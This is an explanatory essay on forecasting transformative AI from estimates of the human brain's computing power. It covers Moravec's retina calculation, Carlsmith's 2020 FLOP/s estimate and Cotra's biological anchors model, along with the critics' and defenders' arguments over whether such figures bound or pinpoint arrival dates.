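# Does the Brain's Computing Power Tell Us When Transformative AI Arrives, If AI Is Not Built Like a Brain?

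## What it means to forecast AI from the brain

Since the 1970s, some researchers have tried to predict when machines will match human intelligence by using neuroscience to estimate how much computation the human brain performs, then using trends in the computer industry to project when computers will be able to perform as much. Much of the method's appeal is that forecasters don't need to know how to build an intelligent machine. Critics see this as a weakness too, because engineers will probably build AI in ways that owe little to brains, and it is then unclear why the brain's computation should help predict when AI will match human intelligence.

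The early forecasts were about machines that equal a human being. More recent ones mostly concern transformative AI, which means AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. Ajeya Cotra wrote a long brain-based forecast for the organisation in 2020. In the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on forecasting transformative artificial intelligence*, she describes transformative AI as AI that speeds up economic growth tenfold, roughly what the Industrial Revolution did when it raised growth from about 0.1% a year to about 1%. Under this definition, the AI could be one system or many, and it doesn't have to resemble a brain.

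### Counting computation

The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in a kind of scientific notation. FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures speed. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day does nearly 10^20 FLOP. Because the figures are so large and so uncertain, people in this field count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For scale, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) lists a graphics chip that then cost about $10,000 at 10^14 FLOP/s and Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, at 4×10^17. Besides fast arithmetic, a chip needs memory, and it sits idle if the numbers do not reach it in time.

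An AI system can use computation both when it is trained and when it is run. As Karnofsky explains in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a programmer can sometimes write out every step of a task, and the computer then carries out the steps with little computation. When nobody can write out the steps, as with telling a dog from a cat in a photograph, researchers train a neural network instead. The network is a large set of adjustable numbers, random at first. It receives an example and produces an answer, and a training program then adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the next answer. The process repeats over perhaps millions of examples. The trained model can then run any number of times, each run using a small fraction of the computation that training took. For example, Carlsmith reports that ResNet-152, an image classifier, uses about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture, while training it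 took about 10^19, a billion times more.

How much computation an AI needs therefore has two answers, one for training it and one for running it. The brain's speed in FLOP/s is most directly relevant to running it. Forecasts from before the current era of trained networks mostly estimated only the compute for running an AI, whereas Cotra's converts the brain's figure into an estimate of training compute.

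### Moravec's calculation

The simplest example of the whole inference comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, whose book *Mind Children* (1988) made it widely known. Moravec had spent years trying to make robots see, and he looked for a part of the nervous system whose job a computer could already do. The retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, seemed to qualify.

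Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, sets out the arithmetic step by step. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each one reports whether there is an edge or some movement in its own small patch of the image. The retina handles about ten such images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or one movement. Multiplying these gives

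10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 operations per second.

In the 1988 book, Moravec scaled his estimate for the retina up to the whole brain by the number of neurons, a factor of about ten thousand, and got 10^13 operations a second. The 1998 paper instead scales by volume, because neurons in the brain are larger than those in the retina, and gets 10^14. Carlsmith attributes the higher figure to the 1988 book, but Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that it came from the later work. These operations are not exactly FLOPs, but the difference hardly matters at this level of precision.

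The second input to the forecast is the trend in computing power. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec wrote that machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century, or doubled about every two years. He equated the retina's billion operations with one Cray 2, a leading supercomputer of the day, so the brain equaled ten thousand of them. At that rate of improvement, computers would close the ten-thousandfold gap in about 27 years, some time in the 2010s.

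The book's own projection was a little faster. It had a $10 million supercomputer reaching ten trillion operations a second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer doing so by 2030. The choice of price matters as much as the neuroscience. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of all such forecasts, had an imaginary Moravec predict human-level AI for about 2010. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied in the comments that this was uncharitable, and that Moravec seemed to mean something like 2010 to 2030 in the book. The 1998 paper supports Christiano, at least for Moravec's later view. In it, Moravec argued that nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person when real people are plentiful, so the date that matters is when the hardware costs about $1,000.

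With computing power doubling every two years, a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves a forecast like this by less than seven years. That helps explain why people have trusted such rough figures. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, made a similar retina calculation in *Brain limits* and got 10^12 to 10^14, a range that shifts the date by about thirteen years on Moravec's trend.

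The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both men started from the retina and had much the same idea of what it does. Anders Sandberg, commenting on the 1998 paper, doubted that such a specialised structure could represent the rest of the brain, and Moravec conceded that it was untypical. Carlsmith's shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), adds that the retina also anticipates motion and adapts to changes of light. Moravec's count includes neither. Estimates based on neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully would put the whole brain at 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith is very unsure of those numbers and suspects that the networks use more computation than necessary. If those numbers were right, Moravec's date would be between twenty and nearly fifty years later.

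### The step from hardware to intelligence

If the estimate of the brain's computing power is right and the trend in hardware continues, we can predict when a machine will have as much computing power as the brain. Predicting when machines will be intelligent requires a further premise, that machines with the brain's computing power will soon match its abilities. The forecast depends on this premise, but a chart of computing power with a horizontal line marked "human brain" doesn't show it.

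*Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, a chapter from Moravec's later book, opens by stating that growing computer power sets the pace for the arrival of intelligent machines. This was a minority opinion when Moravec first came to it. In the 1970s John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's adviser, held that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

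Moravec's evidence was a series of cases in which programs gained new abilities as computers got faster. At the end of the 1980s, when ordinary computers reached ten million instructions a second, programs that could read most printed text came into use, relying on hand-built detectors for the parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 million instructions a second, programs appeared that learned unusual typefaces from examples. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson objected that reading, speech, vision and chess were the fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought computers were too slow for them. Those researchers worked instead on problems they thought were limited by a lack of knowledge, and there was no particular reason to expect faster computers to bring progress on those.

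Moravec replied that most of human intelligence is unconscious and needs both enormous computation and enormous stores of knowledge. When pressed again, he conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received vastly more computing power, but he maintained that "under current circumstances, I think computer power is the pacing factor for AI." This claim is narrower than the one on the chart, because it describes what was holding researchers back in 1998 and could stop being true well before the lines crossed. Moravec separately expected the software to come from robotics, which would build up abilities step by step, roughly as evolution had, with growing commercial demand paying for the work.

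Yudkowsky generalizes the objection. He argues that the date of human-level AI depends on the computing power available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of that knowledge. Only the first can be extrapolated from a graph. Moravec noted that by 2004 several supercomputers had passed ten trillion operations a second, though none was available for robotics. Cotra's more elaborate forecast keeps a version of the premise. According to Karnofsky, it assumes that if someone could pay for all the computation needed to train a model on the key tasks, transformative AI would probably follow.

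### Yardstick and simulation

Most brain-based forecasts use the brain as a yardstick, a known case in which a certain amount of computation is enough for a certain range of abilities. People often object that the brain's computing power should not matter if AI will not be a copy of the brain, but these forecasts do not assume that it will be.

Moravec's 1998 estimate of 10^14 operations a second comes to about 1,000 for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which he says is probably not enough to simulate a neuron. The estimate is instead for efficient programs that produce the same results as a group of a thousand or so neurons, by whatever method. The retina calculation is likewise based on the computing power a robot vision program needs, regardless of how the retina's cells work.

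Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge across a river that already has one bridge. To find out whether they have enough bricks, the builder can count the bricks in the existing bridge or, if it is steel, try to estimate how many bricks would do the same job. Either method may show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not how many fewer would also be enough. The number of bricks "equivalent" to a steel bridge is not well defined until one specifies what the bricks must do. Carlsmith likewise asks only how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can. He thinks 10^15 is more likely than not enough, given the right software, and puts the probability that more than 10^21 is needed below 10%.

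A simulation has to reproduce the brain's inner workings, and the computing power it needs depends on the level of detail. Carlsmith cites estimates by Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that range from 10^15 FLOP/s for a coarse model of populations of neurons to 10^43 FLOP/s for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. Computing power may not be the main obstacle. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but as of 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations. Unlike Moravec's forecast, a forecast of when someone will copy a human brain would have to account for these difficulties.

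### What can differ, and what would have to hold

Forecasting AI from the brain is difficult mainly because a machine that does not copy the brain can differ from it in several ways, and each difference may change how much computation the machine needs.

One is the hardware. Neurons are slow and noisy and work in parallel by the billion, while a chip can perform billions of exact steps one after another, so a task that takes a great deal of activity in a brain may take little in a chip, and perhaps vice versa. Another is the learning procedure, which turns an untrained system into a capable one. A procedure that extracts less from each example must process more examples, which raises the training compute even if the finished system needs little compute to run. The third is the learned solution, meaning the method the finished system uses to do the task. In Carlsmith's example, a person multiplying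 two long numbers mentally uses a large number of nerve signals, while a computer needs one FLOP. But evolution did not shape the brain for multiplication, and the comparison might be quite different for recognising a predator.

These differences can occur separately. A network could run on silicon and learn by a procedure unlike the brain's but reach much the same solution, or it could imitate the brain's wiring and reach a different one.

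Let B be the computation that suffices to do what the brain does in something like the brain's way, and let M be the computation that transformative AI will need with the methods engineers have when they build it. The brain is a good guide to M if there are grounds for expecting the ratio of M to B to be about a particular size, even if that size is a hundredth or a hundred. But if the ratio could as easily be a thousandth as a thousand, the uncertainty spans six orders of magnitude, or forty years on the trend that Moravec used, and a perfect measurement of the brain would not reduce it. So B is evidence about a machine built in another way only if something limits the ratio, such as a difficulty in the tasks themselves that evolution and engineers both have to overcome. It is evidence about the date only if a shortage of computation is also what is delaying the machine.

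## From the brain to a training cost

In 2020, Carlsmith tried to estimate B, the computation sufficient to do what the brain does. He is a philosopher by background and consulted more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists. He presents his figures as back-of-the-envelope calculations in a field with no consensus.

### Counting spikes

A neuron signals by sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, along a fibre to other neurons. At each junction, or synapse, the spike pushes the receiving neuron's voltage up or down, and if that voltage crosses a threshold, the receiving neuron fires its own spike. Carlsmith gives most weight to a method that counts these events and estimates how much arithmetic a computer would need to reproduce the effect of each one.

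The brain has about 10^11 neurons and somewhere between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. Several older estimates assumed that each synapse receives around a hundred spikes a second, which the brain could not afford. On one calculation that Carlsmith cites, an average of just 1.8 spikes a second per neuron in the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. He settles on 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which gives

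10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second.

At the low end, Carlsmith allows one FLOP per spike, because the computer only has to add the strength of the synapse to the receiving neuron's voltage. He credits this simple model to Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the head of Anthropic. At the high end, he allows 100 FLOP per spike to account for how a synapse's effect rises and fades over several milliseconds. The result is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

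The computer must also work out when each neuron fires. If it treats a neuron like a unit in an artificial network and updates it a hundred times a second, the whole brain needs about 10^13 FLOP/s. A model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons, raises this to about 10^15. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the flow of ions through a neuron's membrane, raises it to about 10^17. Synapses outnumber neurons by a thousand to one or more, but firing can take about as much computation as the synapses do because these models update every neuron at every time step, even when no spike has arrived.

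Learning adds only modestly to the estimate of the brain's computing power. Simple rules for strengthening or weakening a synapse take perhaps three to five FLOP per update, and gradient descent, the standard method for training artificial networks, adds about as much compute as running the network takes. New synapses grow too rarely to matter. The brain also has about as many glia, or non-neuronal cells, as neurons, and some of them help process information. But one estimate finds that a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron, and Carlsmith doubts that glia change the total much.

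These counts all fall between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, but they are not independent. Carlsmith says he began with one FLOP per spike, then noticed that two more orders of magnitude would cover most of the known complications.

### Why the range is so wide

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from how often they count a synapse's computation. Carlsmith counts it only when a spike arrives. If a simulation has to update every synapse every millisecond, the estimate starts at 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, before any allowance for complexity.

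Another source is the neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive most of its inputs and may do some processing of their own. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained an artificial network to imitate a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers and about 2×10^10 FLOP/s, which would come to about 10^21 FLOP/s for a whole brain. When the researchers removed the effect of one type of receptor, a far smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough. Carlsmith gives the seven-layer result limited weight because it was new and the researchers thought a smaller network might do. He also points out that predicting a system can take more computation than the system can usefully perform, as when a supercomputer predicts a hurricane.

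The estimate could also be far too high. Someone who applied the same method to a graphics chip without understanding how it worked would assume one FLOP per transistor per clock cycle. The chip has about 2×10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles a second, so the estimate would be 2×10^19 FLOP/s, or 200,000 times the chip's real capacity of about 10^14 FLOP/s. Counting synapses may overestimate the brain's computation in the same way. Recordings from local networks of thousands of neurons suggest that about ten variables can describe most of their joint activity, perhaps because the brain uses many unreliable cells to represent one quantity.

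Neuroscientists cannot yet settle these questions by experiment. They don't know what most of the brain's circuits are for, so they can't tell whether a simplified model of a circuit still does its job. Carlsmith found that some experts start from simple models and ask for evidence that more detail matters, while others start from the full biology and ask for evidence that any of it can be left out. An expert's answer can therefore depend heavily on where they start.

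One of Carlsmith's checks is to scale up from an artificial system that does part of the brain's work, as Moravec did with the retina. An efficient image classifier running ten times a second uses about 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith guesses what share of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much larger the classifier would have to be to match a person, and gets between 10^13 and 3×10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. This agrees with the other range, but he admits he made up some of the inputs, and the two guesses are so loosely constrained that the method could support a wide range of answers.

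The brain's energy supply gives a better argument for an upper limit. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, about 3×10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7×10^21 bits a second. If each useful step in the brain erases at least one bit, and one FLOP is enough to replace that step, then 7×10^21 FLOP/s is enough for everything the brain does. Neither condition is a law of physics, because a computation can in principle avoid erasing bits. But the brain seems far less efficient than that. A single spike in the cortex uses at least ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing one bit.

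Carlsmith also sketches a comparison of how fast brains and computers move information. One version gives 10^14 FLOP/s or less and another gives 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s, but he puts little weight on either. His median estimate for a model that works roughly as the brain does is around 10^15 FLOP/s.

### Cotra's anchors

Carlsmith's figure estimates the computation needed to run a mind. Cotra, his colleague at Open Philanthropy, used it to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and when a developer could afford that much. Karnofsky finds her report the most informative forecast of transformative AI. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explained the structure of her model in a 2022 guide.

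Cotra treats the brain as proof that some process can produce general intelligence, and then asks how much computation that process used. The answer depends on whether she counts one person's childhood or all of evolution as the brain's training. She also considers a different question, which is how much computation it would take to train an artificial network the size of the brain. She turns these possibilities into six anchors, each with a probability distribution over training compute and a weight for how plausible she finds it.

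| Anchor | What sets the training compute | Median, FLOP | Weight | What biology supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% | The starting total |
| Short-horizon network | Training a network of the brain's size, with a horizon of 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10^32 | 15% | Model size |
| Medium-horizon network | The same, with a horizon of 10^3 to 10^6 seconds | 3×10^34 | 30% | Model size |
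| Long-horizon network | The same, with a horizon of 10^6 to 10^9 seconds | 10^37 | 20% | Model size |
| Genome | Training a model as fast as the brain, with one parameter per byte of the genome | 10^33 | 10% | Model speed and number of parameters |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | The starting total |
| None of these | More than any of the anchors suggests | none given | 10% | Nothing |

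### The lifetime and evolution anchors

The lifetime anchor starts from a simple multiplication. Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds, so with Carlsmith's central figure

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

Cotra's median is ten thousand times higher. Epoch AI gives 10^27 FLOP as the figure based on the brain's speed and 10^28 FLOP as her final median. A brain would have to run at 10^18 FLOP/s to perform 10^27 FLOP in 10^9 seconds. That speed is above the top of Carlsmith's main range, so the 10^27 figure probably already includes a large upward adjustment.

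Epoch AI also reports why Cotra thought the simple figure was too low. Machines are generally less efficient than their natural counterparts. If so little computation were enough, there would also have been a good chance that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II, had already been trained with enough to be transformative. Investors would also have been overlooking an enormous profit, which is hard to believe if markets are even roughly efficient.

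Later models strengthened that argument. Google trained its language model PaLM in 2022 with about 2.5×10^24 FLOP, more than twice the product above, and PaLM did not transform the economy. This is evidence that 10^24 FLOP was not enough with the methods of that time. It doesn't rule out every version of the lifetime anchor, since a brain at the top of Carlsmith's range would have used 10^26 FLOP by age 32.

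The evolution anchor treats natural selection as a search that produced the human brain. Cotra assumes that about 10^21 of our ancestors and their relatives were alive at any one time, and that each performed, on average, as much computation as a nematode, a tiny worm. If the first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or 2×10^16 seconds, her total of 10^41 FLOP implies about 5,000 FLOP/s per animal. The population, the average nervous system and the way to count its operations are very uncertain. Engineers may also search far more efficiently than mutation and selection did, in which case the total would be a poor guide to how much computation they will need.

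### The network anchors

Most of Cotra's weight is on a different approach. She takes from the brain only the size of the finished model, and uses evidence from machine learning to estimate what it would cost to train. The calculation is

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × horizon length × number of samples.

A subjective second is the time in which a model processes as much data as a person does in one second. People read about three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words. Measuring computation per subjective second adjusts for differences in speed. A model that runs on a thousand times the brain's FLOP/s but processes 3,000 to 4,000 words a second does about as much computation per word as a person. Cotra assumes a transformative model would need roughly as much computation per subjective second as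 the brain does in one second.

The horizon length is how much experience a model must process before one can tell whether a change to it helped or hurt. It can be as short as a single statement when the task is to say whether that statement is true, but a research project may have a much longer horizon because the results of a decision may not be clear for months. Cotra's short horizons run up to about 17 minutes of experience, medium horizons up to about 12 days, and long horizons up to about 32 years. Within each range, she treats every order of magnitude as equally likely.

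Cotra bases the number of samples on machine learning. She assumes that the model has about as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) relative to its computing needs as networks had in 2020. She then estimates how many samples it would take to train that many parameters using scaling laws, the measured relationships between a network's size and the data it needs.

The short-horizon anchor shows how large the product becomes. Take 10^15 FLOP per subjective second and a horizon of 30 seconds, which is about the middle of the band in orders of magnitude. Working back from the published median of 10^32 FLOP then gives about 3×10^15 samples:

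10^15 FLOP per second × 30 seconds × 3×10^15 samples ≈ 10^32 FLOP.

If the machine needed ten times the brain's computation per subjective second, a tenth as many samples would give the same total. With the first set of numbers, the model would process about 10^17 seconds of experience, or three billion years, a hundred million times what a person has by the age of 32. This anchor and the simple lifetime product of 10^24 both take the size of the learner from the brain, so the whole gap between them comes from that difference in experience. Each move to a longer band of horizons adds about two and a half orders of magnitude to the median.

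The genome anchor uses the same formula with far fewer parameters. The human genome holds no more than about a gigabyte of information, far less than a list of the brain's synapses would take, so Cotra supposes that a model could have as few parameters as the genome has bytes. A model with fewer parameters needs fewer samples, but each sample here lasts years, because the only feedback on a genome is how the animal that carries it fares. The anchor is still eight orders of magnitude below evolution's total, mainly because it assumes that engineers can use gradients, which indicate how to change each parameter to improve the result, whereas evolution relies on random mutations. Cotra raised her estimate for this anchor somewhat because AI systems at the time looked little like genomes.

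### From a cost to a date

To turn these amounts into a date, Cotra projects three trends. In her projections, the price of computation halves about every two and a half years until it has fallen by six orders of magnitude. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's richest country. Algorithmic progress halves the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors. The evidence for this last rate was a study of image-recognition programs that found a 44-fold gain in efficiency over several years from 2012, but Cotra assumed slower progress than that.

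Together these trends determine effective compute, which is computation multiplied by the gains from better methods since a chosen year, here 2020. If computing requirements and the price of computation both halve every two and a half years while spending doubles every two years, the effective compute of the largest affordable training run grows tenfold about every two and a half years. Once spending reaches its ceiling, tenfold growth takes about four years.

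The $10,000 chip that Carlsmith lists, running at 10^14 FLOP/s for three years, performs about 10^22 FLOP, or 10^18 per dollar. At that price, the medium-horizon anchor's 3×10^34 FLOP would have cost $30 quadrillion in 2020. The spending ceiling was then about $200 billion, so cheaper computing and better algorithms together had to cut the cost by a factor of about 150,000. If the cost falls tenfold about every four years, that takes until the early 2040s. This rough estimate is too early because it ignores electricity, idle chips and the limits on algorithmic progress.

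Cotra's model does this for whole distributions. For each year, it finds the probability under each anchor that the training run is affordable, multiplies it by the anchor's weight, and adds up the results. The 10% of weight on "none of these" contributes nothing, so the total cannot exceed 90%. The sum is about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra rounded this to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says the date no longer seems plausible and puts most current estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

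The median falls in the early 2050s largely because of the medium-horizon anchor. The anchors that require less training compute (lifetime, short-horizon and genome) have a combined weight of 30%, and adding the medium-horizon anchor brings the total above 50%. Cotra trusted the ends of the distribution less than the middle. She thought the model overestimated the probability of transformative AI by early dates, because regulation or some other unforeseen obstacle could cause delays, and underestimated it by late dates, because researchers would probably have found routes other than scaling up the methods of 2020.

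### How much of the forecast is biology

Only the lifetime and evolution anchors, which together hold 15% of the weight, start from a total amount of computation that took place in nature. The genome anchor takes two quantities from biology and the rest from machine learning. The three network anchors hold 65% of the weight and take only the size of the model from the brain. Their number of samples comes from experiments on artificial networks, and their horizon lengths from judgements about which tasks a transformative model must learn. The trends used to calculate the date are not based on biology.

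The estimate of the brain's FLOP/s enters the network anchors' calculation twice. A higher estimate implies a larger model, which needs more computation for each second of experience and, because it has more parameters, more training samples. If the samples grow in proportion to the parameters, a tenfold error in the brain's FLOP/s changes the training compute a hundredfold. On Cotra's trends, that moves the date by five to eight years. Going from Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s to either end of his main range would move it by about 10 to 17 years.

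The choice of horizon has a comparable effect. The short-horizon and long-horizon medians are five orders of magnitude apart, or 13 to 21 years on the same trends, and Cotra named horizon length as her largest source of uncertainty. To reduce that uncertainty, researchers would have to find out how much of what a transformative model must do can be learned from tasks with quick feedback. This is a question about machine learning, so a better measurement of the brain would not answer it.

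## Possibility proof, upper limit or best guess

Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to build transformative AI by training a single very large model. Both her defenders and her critics doubt that engineers will build it that way. How much this matters depends on whether the estimate of the brain's computing power is meant as a possibility proof, an upper limit or a best guess.

### Four claims

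Let X be an amount of training compute that a forecaster has derived from brains or their evolution. The forecaster might use X to support any of four claims about M, the amount that transformative AI will actually need.

The weakest claim is that M is finite, meaning that general intelligence is possible with some finite amount of computing. This requires only that the brain is a physical system and that computers can reproduce the parts of its behaviour that matter. The claim holds no matter how engineers build AI, but it doesn't tell us when AI will arrive. Yudkowsky accepts it, and compares AI to nuclear weapons and aeroplanes, which people predicted without being able to name the years they would arrive (1945 and 1903).

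A stronger claim is that X is probably enough. X is then a soft upper bound on M, meaning that M is probably no larger than X. This requires that some way of using X would work and that somebody could carry it out. The claim still holds if engineers use another method, because they would have little reason to switch to one that needed more computation.

A forecaster can also claim that X is the best estimate of M. X would be too high if engineers found a method that needs less computing power, and too low if they ran into a difficulty the forecaster overlooked. X is a good central estimate only if these possibilities roughly balance. To judge that, the forecaster has to know something about how much computing power the actual method will need compared with the one in the calculation, which is hard if nobody has thought of the actual method yet.

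The strongest claim is that at least X is necessary, so a single method that used less would refute it. People assume this claim when they argue that machines can't match us until they have as much computing power as a brain. It would be true if evolution had found a design that uses nearly the least computing power possible, or if engineers could do no better than evolution. Carlsmith's estimate doesn't support the claim, because it only gives an amount that would be enough.

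Cotra did not make this last claim. In a 2021 interview with the AXRP podcast, she said she had in mind a virtual human, a program that could do a remote employee's work about as well, as quickly and as cheaply. She called this "sufficient if not quite necessary" for transformative AI. She then adjusted the brain's figure, taking off about one order of magnitude because a transformative model need not do everything a brain does, and adding about two because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. Her median model was therefore ten times the size of the brain. With these adjustments, she was estimating M rather than only showing that some amount is enough.

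### The cheaper-route argument

Cotra's main reply to the objection that engineers will build AI differently is that once people can afford to develop transformative AI by the route whose cost she estimated, somebody will plausibly do so by "that route or any cheaper route." She applies this to a transition brought about by many separate technologies, and to a new paradigm, or general way of building AI, that does not descend from today's machine learning. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, quotes this passage of her report in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021).

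The argument has four premises:

1. The costed route would work if somebody spent the estimated amount of computation on it.
2. By a certain year, somebody can afford that much.
3. By then they also have everything else the route needs, such as data, training environments and enough research time.
4. Somebody will want to take the route, unless a cheaper one has already led to transformative AI.

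If all four hold, transformative AI arrives by that year, whichever method gets there first.

Since the arrival date is the earliest date on any route, adding routes can bring it forward but not delay it. Suppose the costed route has a 50% chance of being open by some year, and a second route has a 30% chance. If the two are independent, the chance that both are still closed is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so the chance that at least one is open is 65%. If they are not independent, that chance can be anywhere from 50% to 80%. In practice it is probably below 65%, because cheap computation helps most approaches to AI, so the routes would tend to open together.

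Cotra's route is also unusually wasteful, because it relies on brute force where a better idea might work. Epoch AI therefore describes the date when somebody could train one giant model as a soft upper bound on the arrival of transformative AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra thought transformative AI might be more likely to come from many interacting projects, as the Industrial Revolution did, but still found the single training run useful as an upper bound.

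### Bounding dates without pinpointing them

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky concedes most of what critics say about Cotra's method. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will produce transformative AI by blind trial and error on very long tasks. He expects narrow systems to prove useful first and to attract money, attention and data. Developers would then use those resources to build broader systems, until some combination of AIs could automate enough of science and technology to transform the economy, possibly without any single decisive training run.

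He contrasts Cotra's model with climate models, which are meant to include every major influence on temperature and so predict a particular value. Her model leaves out some influences on AI that are almost certain to matter. He therefore uses it to judge which probabilities would be hard to defend.

| Year | Karnofsky's probability of transformative AI by then | Range he finds defensible | What Cotra's projections imply for that year |
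|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% | Enough computation in some scenarios, but not if long-horizon tasks are important |
| 2060 | About 50% | 25% to 75% | Enough to train models ten times the brain's size on tasks that take a huge amount of computation to attempt even once |
| 2100 | About two in three | One in three to 90% | As much computation as all animals in history have performed |

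The reasoning behind these numbers is partly informal. Karnofsky would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. By then, developers would have had far more computation than they seem to need, and 40 years to solve other problems, which is about as long as the time between the Apple IIe's release and his essay. On most subjects, he would express that mild surprise as a probability of 60% to 65%. Here he lowers it to 50% because he thinks that people who predict something so dramatic carry a burden of proof.

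That adjustment makes Karnofsky's forecast later than the one he is defending. Cotra's model passes 50% in 2052, eight years before his forecast does. If he had relied only on the argument that there is a route needing less computing power, he would have treated her probabilities as minimums and given higher ones. So he must think that some of the argument's premises could fail, or that arguments of this kind should generally get less weight.

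### Would the costed route work?

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, an imaginary representative of Open Philanthropy asks whether the calculation is at least a soft upper bound. Yudkowsky answers that it assumes the design whose computing needs it estimates can produce human-level intelligence at all, which he thinks is probably false. He suspected that the exact architecture of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained with the methods of the day, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten credited Cotra's report with being right about scaling.

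He also argues that the first successful system may have a large component that is not a neural network, in which case Cotra's parameter counts might not describe anything in it. This is a good objection to her figure as a best estimate of M, but a weaker one to it as an upper bound. If a large network would have worked with a certain amount of compute, that remains true even if somebody succeeds earlier with something else.

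Karnofsky replies that he does not expect the exact GPT architecture to work either, but that something fairly close to it is a strong contender. Developers would also have decades to improve the design and create better training environments. He calls this modified version of the premise "tentative and probably true." The bound he defends is therefore looser than an estimate for one specified design, because it rests on a judgement that at least one similar design will work with roughly the same computing power. Neuroscience can't settle whether that judgement is correct.

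For the evolution anchor, the doubt is more about how much computation it would take. Evolution produced human intelligence, so a sufficiently faithful repetition should be able to do so again. But Cotra's 10^41 FLOP covers only the activity of nervous systems, and a developer repeating evolution would also have to simulate the environment in which the animals lived and competed. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* therefore objects to treating the figure as a true upper bound. It quotes Cotra as being less sure that the models would use more computation than their environment, though she thought it likely. If the environment used more, even 10^41 FLOP might not be enough.

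### Is computation the main obstacle?

The cheaper-route argument also fails if developers can afford the computation but lack something else. Karnofsky says that Cotra's model treats computation as the only major obstacle, and that it probably isn't. Developers also need researchers, experiments and, above all, a way to let a model attempt the important tasks a huge number of times, which could be prohibitively difficult.

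Greghb, a commenter on Karnofsky's reply who had worked on tests of language models, thinks this problem may be as important as computation. GPT-3 learned by predicting the next word, and people had already written vast amounts of text for it to learn from. Greghb calls this lucky, because other abilities may have no such supply of examples. Some of the text comes from physics textbooks with answers at the back, and a model that could solve the exercises would predict those answers better. But greghb saw no way to tell whether there were enough such passages to teach a model physics, or even whether GPT-3 was learning any.

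Another commenter replied that money can usually buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on the computation for one training run could spend another $1 billion to pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year for five years to create data and training environments. Greghb answered that this impression comes from looking at the tasks researchers have already tackled, which they chose partly because the data were easy to get.

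In a later comment that is evidently his, Karnofsky agrees with much of this and finds it a stronger objection than the ones Yudkowsky emphasises, but he still accepts Cotra's overall estimates. If computation became plentiful and data scarce, he expects that developers would work on getting more data, and several decades would give them a long time to do it. They could collect records of people at work, or design products that gather data as people use them. They might also let AIs compete with one another, since he thinks that much of what made the human environment challenging was other humans.

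The evidence that computation is the main obstacle comes mostly from the history of AI. Epoch AI notes that many successful designs were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computation to run them. It estimates that computation has grown ten-billion-fold since 2010, compared with the 44-fold gain in efficiency that Cotra used as evidence of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* concludes that the supply of useful computation matters most to progress and will probably continue to. On that basis it defends a 47% probability of transformative AI before 2043.

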